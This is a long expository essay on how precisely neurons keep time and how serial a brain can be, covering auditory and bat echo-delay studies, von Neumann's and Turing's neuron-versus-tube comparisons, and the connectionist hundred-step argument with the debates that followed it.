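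But *Physiological Evidence for a Midline Spatial Channel in Human Auditory Cortex* argues for a third group of cells, tuned to the middle. And people who have had a stroke on one side of the midbrain can still locate some sounds, which is hard to explain if the brain locates sounds by comparing the two sides. Leibold and Groß (2025) propose in *A mammalian inferior colliculus model for sound source separation* that midbrain cells combine signals from two brainstem areas in different proportions. In their model, this lets each cell favor a particular direction, as in a map, without an array of delay lines.

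Keine and Englitz (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, still describe the source of the delays and the role of inhibition as open questions. The dispute doesn't affect the basic explanation of microsecond hearing, because all sides accept that cells in the olive detect coincidences.

### Why pooling helps

Single spikes are less precise than the behavior they support. Averaging many neurons reduces random errors in timing, just as it does for other values. Let σ be the standard deviation of each neuron's timing error, and suppose the errors of N neurons are independent. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the N times has variance Nσ². The average is the sum divided by N, which divides the variance by N². That leaves σ²/N, and the standard deviation of the average is

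σ/√N

With σ = 100 µs and N = 1,000, this is 3.2 µs. A hundred neurons are enough for 10 µs.

*Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* (Luo, Macias and colleagues, 2018) made the same calculation for the big brown bat, using recordings from the midbrain of awake bats listening to simulated calls. The timing of the most precise single neuron varied by 140 µs from trial to trial. The combined electrical signal of many neurons firing together, recorded by an electrode outside the cells, varied by as little as 53 µs for the same call and 17 µs for a shorter one. Nobody knows whether or how the bat's brain uses this combined signal.

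Averaging is less effective when the neurons' errors are correlated. If every pair of neurons has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which falls only to σ²ρ as N grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, averaging a thousand neurons reduces a 100 µs error to 32 µs, and averaging a million gives almost no further improvement. Errors become correlated when neurons share inputs, since one late spike makes all its targets late, and when a change in loudness shifts the timing of many cells at once. Comparing the ears removes some of this shared error, because a delay that affects both sides equally cancels out.

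Real circuits also fall short of a perfect average. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, 50 neurons that fired within 1 ms of each other produced a combined signal about four times as precise as one neuron's, compared with seven times under the formula. When the firing spread over 10 ms, adding neurons hardly helped. Keine and Englitz count only four to eight excitatory fibers reaching each cell in the mammalian olive, so a cell can be at most three times as precise as a single input. Most of the averaging must happen across many such cells.

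### Electric fish and bats

Some animals detect timing differences far smaller than 10 µs. Weakly electric fish surround themselves with an oscillating electric field and sense distortions in it with receptors in their skin. Gary Rose and Walter Heiligenberg reported in 1985 that these fish respond to timing differences of less than a microsecond between parts of the body. Luo and colleagues put the limit at 0.4 to 1 µs, and cite evidence that single neurons in the fish's brain respond to differences as small as 1 µs.

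The electric fish's timing circuit has parts similar to the owl's. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* lists phase-locked spikes, delay lines, coincidence detectors and synapses that pass current directly from cell to cell, which avoids the variable delay of releasing a transmitter. If each input had 10 µs of independent jitter, the fish would have to average about 600 inputs to reach 0.4 µs. The electric sense is much less precise in space than in time. Babineau, Lewis and Longtin (2007), in *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish*, found that the electrical image on the fish's skin is fairly blurred.

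The most extreme claim concerns bats, which judge distance by the delay between a call and its echo. To choose the nearer of two targets, a bat typically needs a difference of 1 to 2 cm, or 60 to 120 µs of delay. James Simmons and colleagues instead played artificial echoes to big brown bats and trained them to pick out the echo whose delay jumped back and forth between two values. In 1990 they reported that the bats could detect jumps of 10 ns (0.01 µs), equivalent to a target moving by less than two thousandths of a millimeter.

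*Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* (Finneran, Jones and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the objections. George Pollak suggested that the echoes overlapped with the bat's own calls and stray sounds. Overlapping sounds cancel at some frequencies and reinforce each other at others, so a tiny change in delay could alter the quality of the sound, which the bat could notice without measuring time. Kristian Beedholm and Bertel Møhl suspected that the delay equipment distorted the signal. Simmons has rejected both explanations. Two other teams confirmed that bats detect jumps of less than a microsecond, but tested only down to hundreds of nanoseconds.

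According to the pooling formula, reaching the claimed 10 ns from 100 µs of jitter would take 100 million independent neurons, more than a mouse has in its whole brain. Averaging over 50 echoes would reduce that to two million. Neurons with less jitter would lower the number further, but any shared error would make 10 ns unattainable. Sub-microsecond timing in bats therefore looks well supported, though 10 ns remains doubtful. Finneran and colleagues gave two dolphins a similar test and found thresholds of 1 to 2 µs, about the smallest jump their equipment could produce.

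### What fine timing leaves unchanged

A circuit can measure a short interval even if it is slow to respond. When Luo and colleagues played a bat a simulated call, the midbrain signal at one recording site came 7.8 ms later, and this delay varied by only 0.075 ms from trial to trial. Any later stage that used the signal still had to wait 7.8 ms for it.

The time a chain of steps takes depends on how long each step takes, not on how precisely it is timed. If each of 50 neural steps takes 10 ms, with an independent error of 10 µs, the chain takes 500 ms, give or take 0.07 ms. Even in the fastest pathways a neural step takes about a millisecond, which limits a chain to roughly a thousand steps a second, not the 100,000 that a precision of 10 µs might suggest. The coincidence cells' leaky membranes do make each step about ten times shorter than in cortex.

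Precise timing can let each step carry more information. A cell that either fires or stays silent during a 10 ms step conveys at most one bit. If the next cell could distinguish 1,000 possible firing times within those 10 ms, one spike could convey about ten bits. Few cells can distinguish spike times that finely. Keine and Englitz argue that the brain can't preserve microsecond accuracy for long, so it has to compare the signals from the two ears early. In mammals this happens three synapses from the receptors in the ear, and the olive passes the result on largely as a firing rate, which slower cells can use.

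## Early comparisons of neurons with electronic switches

Most of the measurements described so far date from the 1960s or later, but the comparison of neurons with electronic switches goes back to the design of the first electronic computers. The mathematician John von Neumann made it in 1945 and kept returning to it until his death in 1957. Over those years, his estimate of how many times faster the switches were rose from a thousand to as much as a hundred thousand.

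### Relays, tubes and synapses in 1945

In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, von Neumann (1945) described a computer that the University of Pennsylvania was planning. To discuss its logic without settling on particular parts, he wrote about abstract elements that are either on or off and can switch one another. Neurons fit this description if one ignores most of their biology. He took his simplified neuron from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had treated neurons as all-or-none units that respond after a fixed delay.

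Von Neumann gave reaction times for three kinds of element. A telegraph relay, a mechanical switch worked by an electromagnet, took about 10 ms. A synapse took about 1 ms, and a vacuum tube could take as little as 1 µs. A neuron was about ten times faster than a relay and up to a thousand times slower than a tube. He noted the figure for neurons as interesting but based his design on the gap between relays and tubes.

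Multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits each takes 729 steps to pair every digit of one with every digit of the other, and combining the results brings the total to between 1,000 and 1,500. Relays working through these steps one at a time would need 10 to 15 seconds, no faster than a desk calculator. Builders of relay machines therefore did many steps at once. Howard Aiken, for instance, added the 27 partial products in pairs, which took five rounds. But halving the time this way took about twice the equipment.

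Vacuum tubes could do a whole multiplication in 1 to 1.5 ms without overlapping any operations. Von Neumann therefore recommended that the EDVAC never do two operations at once if that required many more tubes. He also expected a machine with fewer parts to be more reliable and to let each tube run faster.

He didn't apply this reasoning to the brain in 1945. At 1 ms a step, a chain of 1,000 to 1,500 neurons would take more than a second, so the argument for having relay machines do many things at once would also apply to a machine made of neurons.

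### A thousand times faster

In a September 1948 lecture to brain researchers in Pasadena, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared the speeds of neurons and vacuum tubes. He said that a neuron responds to a stimulus in about half a millisecond but needs at least 5 ms to recover fully and respond again. He considered the recovery time the one that matters. A tube could switch a million times a second, which made it 5,000 times faster. He lowered this ratio to 2,000 because tubes in computers rarely switched at every opportunity.

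The tube paid heavily for this speed. It took up about a billion times the volume of a neuron and used about a billion times the energy. Von Neumann concluded that it was roughly a million times less efficient. The ENIAC, with its 20,000 tubes, weighed 30 tons and drew 150 kilowatts, while the brain fitted some 10 billion neurons inside a skull. He traced the difference to the gap across which each device controls a current, about 1 mm in a tube and, by his estimate, 1 µm in the membrane of a neuron. A thousandfold difference in length gives a billionfold difference in volume. (Membranes are really about a hundred times thinner than that, so the neat agreement is partly luck.)

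Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, also put the ratio at about a thousand, without giving separate times for the two parts. The English mathematician was asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation, and he thought existing machines were probably fast enough. The thousandfold advantage gave them a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed elsewhere. He saw the main problem as programming. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would do, and that sixty people each writing a thousand digits a day might finish the program in fifty years. (That comes to about 1.1 billion digits.)

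Turing's speed margin is as large as he said only if the machine has a part for every nerve cell it imitates, because a machine with fewer parts must use each one for many cells in turn. By von Neumann's count of parts, 20,000 tubes running a thousand times faster than neurons do as much switching as 20 million neurons, or one five-hundredth of a brain. Turing could reply that a conversation doesn't need the whole brain, since he believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of its storage.

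### The argument of 1958

Von Neumann wrote his fullest comparison in 1955 and 1956 for lectures at Yale. Bone cancer kept him from finishing or delivering them, and Yale published the manuscript after his death as *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). In it he again distinguished the time a signal takes to cross a synapse, a few tenths of a millisecond, from the time the neuron needs to recover, which he now put at 15 ms. Tubes and transistors reacted in 0.1 to 1 microsecond. By his estimate, they were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times as fast as neurons.

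| Text | Time for a neuron | Time for a tube or transistor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1945 | 1 ms (synaptic delay) | 1 µs | 1,000 |
| Von Neumann, 1948 | 5 ms (recovery) | 1 µs | 5,000, lowered to 2,000 |
| Turing, 1950 | not given | not given | about 1,000 |
| Von Neumann, 1958 | 15 ms (recovery) | 0.1 to 1 µs | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Much of the increase comes from a change in what von Neumann timed. Recovery limits how often one neuron can fire, and therefore its throughput. A signal passing down a chain of different neurons doesn't have to wait for any of them to recover, so the number it can cross in a given time depends on latency instead. His own figure for crossing a synapse would allow a few thousand steps a second, giving a speed ratio of a few hundred to a few thousand.

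Von Neumann also compared neurons with transistors in size and power use. A brain of about a liter with 10¹⁰ neurons has 10⁻⁷ cm³ for each one, whereas transistor equipment of the time took up 10 to 100 cm³ per transistor. The brain uses 10 watts, or 10⁻⁹ W per neuron, compared with about a tenth of a watt for a transistor. Neurons therefore took up less space and used less power by factors of about 10⁸ to 10⁹. Electronics switched faster, and dividing by the ratio of speeds reduces the neurons' advantage to about 10⁴. For the same volume or power, neurons could thus perform about 10,000 times as many switching actions in a given time.

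Von Neumann concluded from these ratios that an efficient machine would use a great many parts at once if they were small, slow and used little energy, but would use few parts and do things one after another if they were bulky and fast. He therefore expected brains to be highly parallel and computers to be mostly serial.

He also saw that the single figure of 10,000 was too simple, because parallel and serial work are not freely interchangeable. Some operations need the results of others, so doing them in parallel may be impossible or may require a different method. A machine that does parallel work serially has to store the early results until it needs them, so von Neumann expected computers to need more memory than brains for the same work.

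### Why errors limit depth

The ratios explain why a brain would use many neurons at once, but they do not show that its chains of steps are short. Von Neumann based that claim on the brain's limited precision.

Computers of the 1950s carried 10 or 12 decimal digits, even though the data were often good to only two or three. Von Neumann explained that long calculations need the extra digits because errors grow. If each of N steps adds a small random error, the total error grows roughly as the square root of N. A machine doing an operation every 20 µs for 48 hours performs about 10¹⁰ of them, so its error grows 100,000-fold. If the error starts at one part in 10¹², the result is still accurate to one part in 10 million.

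The greater danger is that later steps amplify earlier errors. If every step enlarges the existing error by 5%, then 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold, enough to reduce 12 good digits to three. More generally, if a calculation starts with a relative error ε and each step multiplies it by 1 + a, the error after D steps is

ε(1 + a)^D

and it reaches a tolerable limit δ when

D = ln(δ/ε) / ln(1 + a)

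If the error grows by 5% per step and must stay below 10%, a calculation that starts with 12-digit numbers can run for about 520 steps, while one that starts with a 1% error can run for only 47.

A nerve fiber signals the strength of a stimulus by its firing rate. Von Neumann estimated that this rate is usually between 50 and 200 pulses a second and gives two or three decimal digits of precision. The code is inefficient but robust. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he had pointed out that sending a number with a million distinguishable values takes a million pulses by counting but only about 20 binary digits. At 125 pulses a second, the rate he gave for a nerve under high pressure, the count would take more than two hours. But losing one pulse hardly changes the count, while losing one binary digit can ruin the number.

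In 1948 von Neumann suspected that the brain must have some unknown technique, perhaps distantly related to the digits of a computer, for keeping its internal errors small. By 1958 he instead inferred that its methods must involve fewer steps in sequence, with less "logical depth" and "arithmetical depth" than ordinary mathematics, because it does very complicated work at a precision too low for any known computer to function. His example was the retina, which reorganizes the image considerably in only three successive synapses.

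The inference holds for a chain in which every step passes its errors on to the next. It is weaker if steps can correct errors, and von Neumann himself had shown how they could. In the discussion after *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he imagined a machine that makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations working on a problem that needs 10¹². It would make 100 errors on average and be useless. If three such machines compare results after every operation and go with the majority, the chance of failure over the whole problem is about one in 33 million. *Probabilistic Logics*, a 1956 paper, extended the idea by showing how to build reliable switching circuits from less reliable ones, according to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*.

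A brain has plenty of neurons for such checks. Spiking also corrects some errors, since a neuron that receives slightly more than enough input sends the same pulse as one that receives much more. Low precision therefore makes long chains of arithmetic unlikely in the brain, but it doesn't rule out every kind of long chain.

People can also carry out deep calculations if they have time. At the 1948 meeting McCulloch mentioned Vega, who computed tables of logarithms to 13 places with some 430 errors. The psychologist Karl Lashley replied that such work consists of many separate simple judgments, none of which requires much accuracy from the nervous system. He had already noted that a person can estimate the number of books on a shelf at a glance but takes much longer to count them. Someone calculating on paper reads a distinct written digit at each step, so errors don't build up as they would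 in a chain of neurons. The limit on depth therefore applies to what a brain does in one quick act, and does not necessarily apply to work done over several hours.

### Which numbers held

Von Neumann estimated that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons and thought the exponent might be off by one. Luo's estimate of about 100 billion is within that range.

His recovery time of 15 ms was too long, since the refractory period ends within a few milliseconds. It is close to the usual figure of 10 ms for a neural step largely by coincidence, because it describes a neuron's recovery rather than the charging of the next cell.

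Von Neumann's estimate of two or three digits of precision depends on how long the receiving cell can collect pulses. He noted that a machine coding numbers by pulse rate needs about 100 pulses for a precision of 1%. At 200 pulses a second, a single nerve fiber would need half a second to reach 1% and five seconds to reach 0.1%, so if the brain uses numbers this precise in quick actions, it must spread them over many neurons. He allowed for something like this by suggesting that relationships between the pulses in different fibers might also carry information.

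The figures for electronics have changed most since von Neumann's comparison. He expected switching times of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ seconds within a decade, and a transistor now switches in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Size and power use have changed even more. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors on a few square centimeters of silicon and draws a few hundred watts, or about 10⁻⁸ W per transistor. That is about ten times his figure for a neuron, whereas a transistor of his day used a hundred million times as much power as a neuron. Size and power use therefore no longer give the reason he had for expecting computers to be serial. Chip designers now use the many available transistors to do operations in parallel, though, as he warned, some steps must still wait for others.

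Von Neumann's largest simplification was to count each neuron as a single switch. He acknowledged that if a neuron's response depends on which combination of its synapses is active, one should count synapses instead, which might raise the number of parts 10 to 100 times. An average neuron has closer to a thousand inputs. In their foreword to the second edition of *The Computer and the Brain*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland multiplied 10¹⁴ synapses by 100 signals a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. With the average firing rates estimated for cortex, 0.16 to 4 spikes a second, the same calculation gives between 1.6 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴. Even the lowest of these estimates strengthens von Neumann's case that the brain works in parallel.

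Later writers have credited von Neumann with more than he wrote. The Churchlands presented the brain as a "massively parallel analog machine" and said that he had suggested this. *Von Neumann on the brain*, a 2015 blog post, objects that he acknowledged the analog side of neurons but never used it to explain the brain's performance. In a foreword to the third edition of the lectures, the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a baseball fielder who decides in a fraction of a second where to throw, and says that von Neumann inferred short chains of steps from the speed of such decisions. The lectures contain no such inference. Von Neumann argued from precision and from the three synapses of the retina. Connectionists, researchers who model the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, later made the argument from time.

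## The hundred-step argument

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, published this connectionist argument in 1982. They argued that because a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond and people do complicated things in a few hundred milliseconds, the brain must do those things in about a hundred steps. In a one-page conference paper, *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), Feldman called this the most obvious limit that biology places on theories of the mind. In 1985 he named it the "100-step program" constraint.

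Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, gave a fuller version and called it the hundred-step rule. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. People can do many tasks, such as naming a picture or deciding whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second.
2. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to do its basic computation.
3. So the brain does these tasks in a chain of about a hundred steps.
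4. The best computer programs for the same tasks are much less general than people and need millions of steps.
5. So the brain doesn't work like those programs. It must do a great many things at once.

Rumelhart (1986) and fellow psychologist James McClelland brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on connectionist models. They estimated that neurons are about a million times slower than computer components and asked readers to imagine slowing an AI program by that factor. A program that took one second would then take more than eleven days. In *Cortical connections and parallel processing*, published the same year, Ballard called it one of the deepest mysteries of the cortex that its neurons are only about a hundred times as fast as the quickest complex behavior.

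The figure of one hundred steps was never exact. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland rule out only methods that need more than about one serial step per millisecond, which would allow 500 steps in half a second. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, give no figure and refer to "a modest number of sequential steps".

### The budget in modern figures

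Only part of the half second is available for thinking. When someone presses a button in response to a picture, the signal takes roughly 50 ms to get from the eye to the cortex, mostly because the retina's light receptors respond slowly. The command to press takes about 25 ms to get from the cortex to the hand, and the muscles need perhaps another 40 ms to build up force. That leaves about 385 ms. The table shows how many steps fit into that time for each of the step times found earlier.

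| Time per neural step | Steps in 500 ms | Steps in 385 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms (strongly coupled cells) | 250 | 192 |
| 5 ms (Feldman's "few milliseconds") | 100 | 77 |
| 10 ms (the usual estimate for cortex) | 50 | 38 |
| 20 ms (weakly driven cells) | 25 | 19 |

With the usual estimate, the budget is about 40 steps. Subtracting the 200 ms that people need just to press a button when a light comes on leaves 300 ms, or 30 steps. This correction strengthens the argument, since a hundred steps was already very few.

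The hundred-step rule applies only to what happens after the picture appears. By then, a person has spent years learning what dogs look like and what to call them, and the volunteers in some naming experiments had already practiced on the same pictures. Recalling an answer can take far fewer steps than working it out. The rule therefore limits the amount of new serial computation in a quick response, but not how long the brain took to prepare for it.

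### Why so few steps require many neurons

A short chain of steps implies massive parallelism only if the task takes a lot of computation. Feldman and colleagues inferred that it does from the millions of steps in AI programs, but those programs may have been inefficient.

The size of the input is better evidence for parallel processing. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. If each neuron can receive 1,000 inputs, 40 neurons working one after another can receive signals from only 40,000 fibers, or 4% of those from one eye. An answer that may depend on any part of the image needs at least 1,000 neurons to cover all the fibers, and most of these neurons must work at the same time. One more neuron can then receive input from all 1,000, so two steps are enough to combine signals from the whole image.

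Searching through possibilities one at a time also uses up the budget quickly. Suppose a program recognizes a letter that may be rotated by trying orientations ten degrees apart until one fits. There are 36 orientations, so even with one neural step for each, the search could take 360 ms.

Rumelhart and McClelland describe a network, designed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that processes all the orientations at once, with a "mapping unit" for each. A feature on the retina, such as a vertical line, gives some support to each feature it could be, depending on the orientation. Most of this support is scattered, but under the correct orientation many features fit the same letter. That letter's units and the mapping unit for that orientation then strengthen each other until one letter and one orientation dominate. This takes several rounds of signals back and forth, but far fewer steps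 than trying the orientations one by one, with several steps per try. The network can handle only one pattern at a time.

*Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) describes how a network could look up a fact, based on a design by Lokendra Shastri. One unit stands for ham, one for the property of taste and one for saltiness. A fourth unit, a linking unit, connects to all three and becomes active when any two of them are active. To find out what ham tastes like, the system activates "ham" and "taste". Only this linking unit receives two signals, and it activates "salty". Another small network then settles on the answer. The lookup takes only a few steps whether the network holds ten facts or a million, because all the linking units check their inputs at the same time. The links also work in the other direction, so "salty" and "pink" together lead to "ham".

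But such shortcuts use up neurons. Feldman considers a network with a separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. With a million fibers from each eye, that would take about 10¹² units, but the brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons. A plausible method must therefore limit the number of neurons it uses as well as the time it takes.

### Whether the limit applies to the mind or only to its hardware

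Connectionists used the rule against what they called classical theories, in which thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols, much as a computer program does. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading defenders of the classical view, replied in the journal *Cognition*. Their main argument for symbols, which did not concern speed, was that only thoughts built from reusable parts would explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

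Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the hundred-step limit rules out only the absurd idea that the brain implements its programs the way an electronic computer does. A classical theory describes which symbols the mind uses and what it does with them, and very different hardware could carry out the same operations. They also doubted that neuron firings were necessarily the right steps to count, and if they aren't, the limit would exclude nothing.

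Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered with an example from arithmetic. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly take 1 from the second and add it to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add a million and a million in under a second, but this method takes a million rounds, which would take nearly three hours at 10 ms each. The time limit therefore rules out some descriptions of what the mind does, however the brain implements them. Chater and Oaksford allowed that neurons might manage ten or a hundred times as many steps as Feldman thought if precise spike timing turned out to matter. They pointed out that the challenge would still stand, because classical methods typically need millions of machine operations.

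Speed matters to a theory of thinking, but the addition example doesn't exclude symbols. The method taught in school, which adds the digits column by column and carries the ones, is also a set of rules for handling symbols. The numbers in the example need only seven columns, so at a few neural steps per column the method stays within the hundred-step limit. The limit rules out long methods, but some classical methods are short enough to meet it.

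The psychologist Donald Broadbent had raised a related objection, that Rumelhart and McClelland's claims about how the brain stores memories belonged to physiology rather than psychology. They replied using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. They saw their models as theories of the algorithm. To work out which algorithm people use, a psychologist has to consider how long each candidate would take on the brain's hardware.

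Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, adds that psychologists had come to treat hardware as unimportant because nearly all computers shared the same basic design. He argues that it may matter a great deal whether a program runs on a processor or a brain, even though it doesn't matter whether it runs on an IBM or an Apple. He grants that one could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, but says it would need more than a hundred steps for all but the simplest tasks.

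Feldman objected to the interpreter as a model of the brain. An interpreter, such as a conventional computer, keeps a program in memory and repeatedly fetches an instruction, works out what it means and carries it out, while almost all of the memory sits idle. At neural speeds each instruction would take several steps, so the 40 steps available would cover perhaps ten instructions. He concluded that the brain's knowledge must be built fairly directly into its wiring. This seems right for responses that take half a second, and the argument for it doesn't depend on whether the wiring represents symbols.

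### More powerful steps and parallel programs

The philosopher Ron Mallon raises two further problems in his lecture notes. One is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. In his example, a person who clicks "print" takes one step, but the computer has to print every letter on the page.

Rumelhart and McClelland assumed that a neuron probably does little more than a single computer instruction, and doubted that anyone could write an interesting program with even 1,000 instructions. This assumption underrates neurons, which add up about a thousand inputs at once. Adding that many inputs in pairs would take ten rounds, so by that measure 40 neural steps correspond to about 400 steps of simple two-input circuits. Simulations by Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that the dendrites of cortical cells may do additional computation.

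Even if we treat a neural step as a larger unit of computation, it still has to finish in about 10 ms. If a step does the work of thousands of instructions, it must do most of that work in parallel, as the connectionists claimed.

Mallon also argues that symbolic programs need not be serial, since a classical system could apply many rules at once. Some psychologists had already proposed this. In John Anderson's theory ACT*, the mind compares all its stored rules with the contents of memory at the same time. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that such theories simply assume that making these comparisons all at once causes no problems. In the networks they had studied, patterns processed at the same time usually interfered with one another. People also mix up items when they handle several at once, and Rumelhart and McClelland thought a good theory should explain those errors.

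This reply shows that parallel rules have a drawback, but not that the brain lacks them. Shastri later built a network that makes rule-based inferences. He and Venkat Ajjanagadde reported in 1993 that the time it needs depends on the number of successive inferences and hardly at all on the number of facts and rules it stores. The network keeps track of who did what to whom by having the units for a person and for that person's role fire at the same time. Such a network handles structured relations within the time limit, which makes the two camps harder to distinguish.

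### Newell's real-time constraint

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence who worked in the symbolic tradition, accepted the time limit. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he sorted human activity into levels by how long it takes, each about ten times slower than the one below. A small circuit of neurons needs about 10 ms to act, a simple deliberate choice takes about 100 ms, and the simplest recognizably thoughtful behavior takes about a second. *Newell's layers*, a set of university lecture notes, lists social behavior as starting at about 1,000 seconds on this scale.

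Newell's "real-time constraint on cognition" starts from the ratio of one second to the 10 ms a neural circuit operation takes, which leaves time for about a hundred operations. He reasoned that each new level of organization needs around ten operations of the level beneath it to accomplish anything, so only two levels fit. A theory that requires five levels between neural circuits and a simple thought can't be right, because each level would slow the result tenfold.

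He designed his own theory, a rule-based system called Soar, to meet the constraint. In Soar, all the rules that match the current situation fire together, which takes about 10 ms, and a decision takes several such rounds, or about 100 ms. The lecture notes include the criticism that Soar ignores how neurons work and can't learn genuinely new symbols. Even so, Soar is direct evidence against the stronger connectionist conclusion, since it uses symbols and rules and keeps to a time limit much like Feldman's. Time limits have become a normal requirement for such theories. *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (Anderson and Lebiere, 2004) lists real-time performance second among its twelve criteria, after flexible behavior.

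### What a few layers can compute

Complexity theory, the study of the resources computations need, provides a way to analyze what a short chain of steps can compute. Its model of a simple neuron is the threshold gate, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A threshold circuit is a network of these gates, and its serial depth is its number of layers.

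Two layers of gates can determine whether an odd number of inputs are on, however many inputs there are. For ten inputs, the first layer has ten gates. The first gate responds if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on up to ten. The output gate adds their outputs with alternating weights of +1 and −1 and responds if the total is at least 1. When seven inputs are on, the first seven gates respond and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output gate responds, indicating an odd number. When six are on, the total is 0 and the output gate does not respond.

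Circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates are much worse at this. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that if the number of layers stays fixed, the number of gates has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even when each gate can read all of them. Threshold circuits can also do harder arithmetic in a few layers. In 1993 Kai-Yeung Siu, Jehoshua Bruck and colleagues showed that threshold circuits of reasonable size can sort a list of numbers in three layers and divide one number by another in four. So 40 layers of threshold gates can do a lot of computation if each layer has enough gates.

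Two layers of gates could compute anything if there were no limit on size. The first layer would need a gate for every possible input pattern, and the output gate would respond to the patterns whose answer is "yes". The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex could cover every pattern of 33 on-off inputs. The eye sends about a million signals, far too many for this method.

Problems at the other extreme seem to need long chains of steps on any hardware. The standard example is to work out the output of the last gate in a circuit, given a list of gates that each take the outputs of earlier ones. The obvious method goes through the gates in order. Any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time can be turned into this one, so a general method for solving the circuit problem in a few parallel rounds would shorten the chain for all of them. Most complexity theorists believe no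 such method exists.

The theory describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, not whether a person can solve a particular small problem within 40 steps. Someone who has seen many circuit puzzles with five gates might answer another at a glance. But if the conjecture is right, no amount of practice would let a brain of fixed size answer arbitrary puzzles with thousands of gates in half a second. Recognizing objects evidently doesn't take that many sequential steps, since people do it so fast.

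### Neurons without a common clock

Counting a brain's steps by dividing the time available by 10 ms treats the brain as though it worked in rounds, like a threshold circuit. Maass (2001), in *On the relevance of time in neural computation and learning*, spelled out what this assumes. A clock would have to divide the whole network's activity into steps. In each step, a neuron would either fire or not, depending only on which neurons fired in the step before, not on when during that step they fired.

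Some nervous systems may come close to running on a clock. In the part of the locust's brain that processes smells, an odor sets off a regular oscillation that could serve as one. Maass cites growing evidence that many other systems don't work this way.

Another common simplification is to ignore the timing of spikes and treat each neuron's firing rate as its output. This fails for quick responses, because each neuron has time for only a spike or two. Maass notes that at least ten stages of neurons can complete a complex computation in 150 ms, an average of at most 15 ms per stage.

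Maass showed that networks could instead use the timing of single spikes to carry graded values, with an earlier spike standing for a larger value. Suppose that each incoming spike, after a delay d, makes the receiving cell's voltage rise steadily at a rate w. The cell fires when the combined rise reaches its threshold θ. With inputs that fire at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the firing time t satisfies

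w₁(t − t₁ − d₁) + w₂(t − t₂ − d₂) + … = θ

and solving for t gives

t = θ/W + [w₁(t₁ + d₁) + w₂(t₂ + d₂) + …]/W

where W is the sum of the rates. The firing time is thus a constant plus a weighted average of the input times. For example, let one input raise the voltage by 1 mV per millisecond and another by 3 mV per millisecond, each after a 1 ms delay, and let the threshold be 8 mV. If the first fires at 0 ms and the second at 2 ms, the cell fires at 4.5 ms. If the first fires 1 ms later, the cell fires 0.25 ms later. If the second does, the cell fires 0.75 ms later. Maass proved that networks using this code can imitate the ordinary artificial networks whose units pass on graded numbers, with only one spike per neuron.

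Feldman and colleagues had dismissed such timing codes because they thought the brain was too noisy for them. They concluded that a neuron sends only a few bits at a time, so the knowledge must lie in the connections between neurons, which is how connectionism got its name. Maass himself called the evidence for this kind of code sparse.

The number of steps is also less definite without a clock. A neuron can respond to the first strong signals it gets and pass them on while others are still arriving, so a later area may start working before an earlier one has finished. The fastest route through the brain could then have many more than 40 neurons in a row, up to about 190 if each took only 2 ms, but its signal would depend on the inputs that arrived early. A step that combines evidence from many cells has to wait for their signals to arrive.

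The 40 steps also need not be 40 different layers. Signals can return to neurons that have already fired, or circulate among the neurons of one area. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analyzed a simulated memory network whose neurons excite one another and concluded that it could retrieve a stored pattern quickly enough to be compatible with the observed speeds, although some researchers had thought recognition was too fast for signals to loop in this way. Each trip around a loop still takes time, but the same neurons can contribute to several steps.

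### Thought that lasts longer than a second

The hundred-step argument applies only to quick responses. At 10 ms a step, the brain can take 6,000 steps in a row in a minute and 360,000 in an hour. A person who thinks for that long can reuse the same circuits, using each result as the input for the next round.

Rumelhart and McClelland had no doubt that tasks lasting seconds or minutes force people to work sequentially, and they offered their networks as accounts of what happens within each stage. They mention the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone understands at first reading. With a little time, a reader can work out that the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man and the man moved. Paper and pencil let people carry out longer sequences of steps, because the page holds results they would otherwise forget.

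The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that parallel processes in a network can look like step-by-step use of rules when described at a higher level. On this view, both sides could be partly right, because networks would describe what happens in a few hundred milliseconds and rules would roughly describe longer reasoning.

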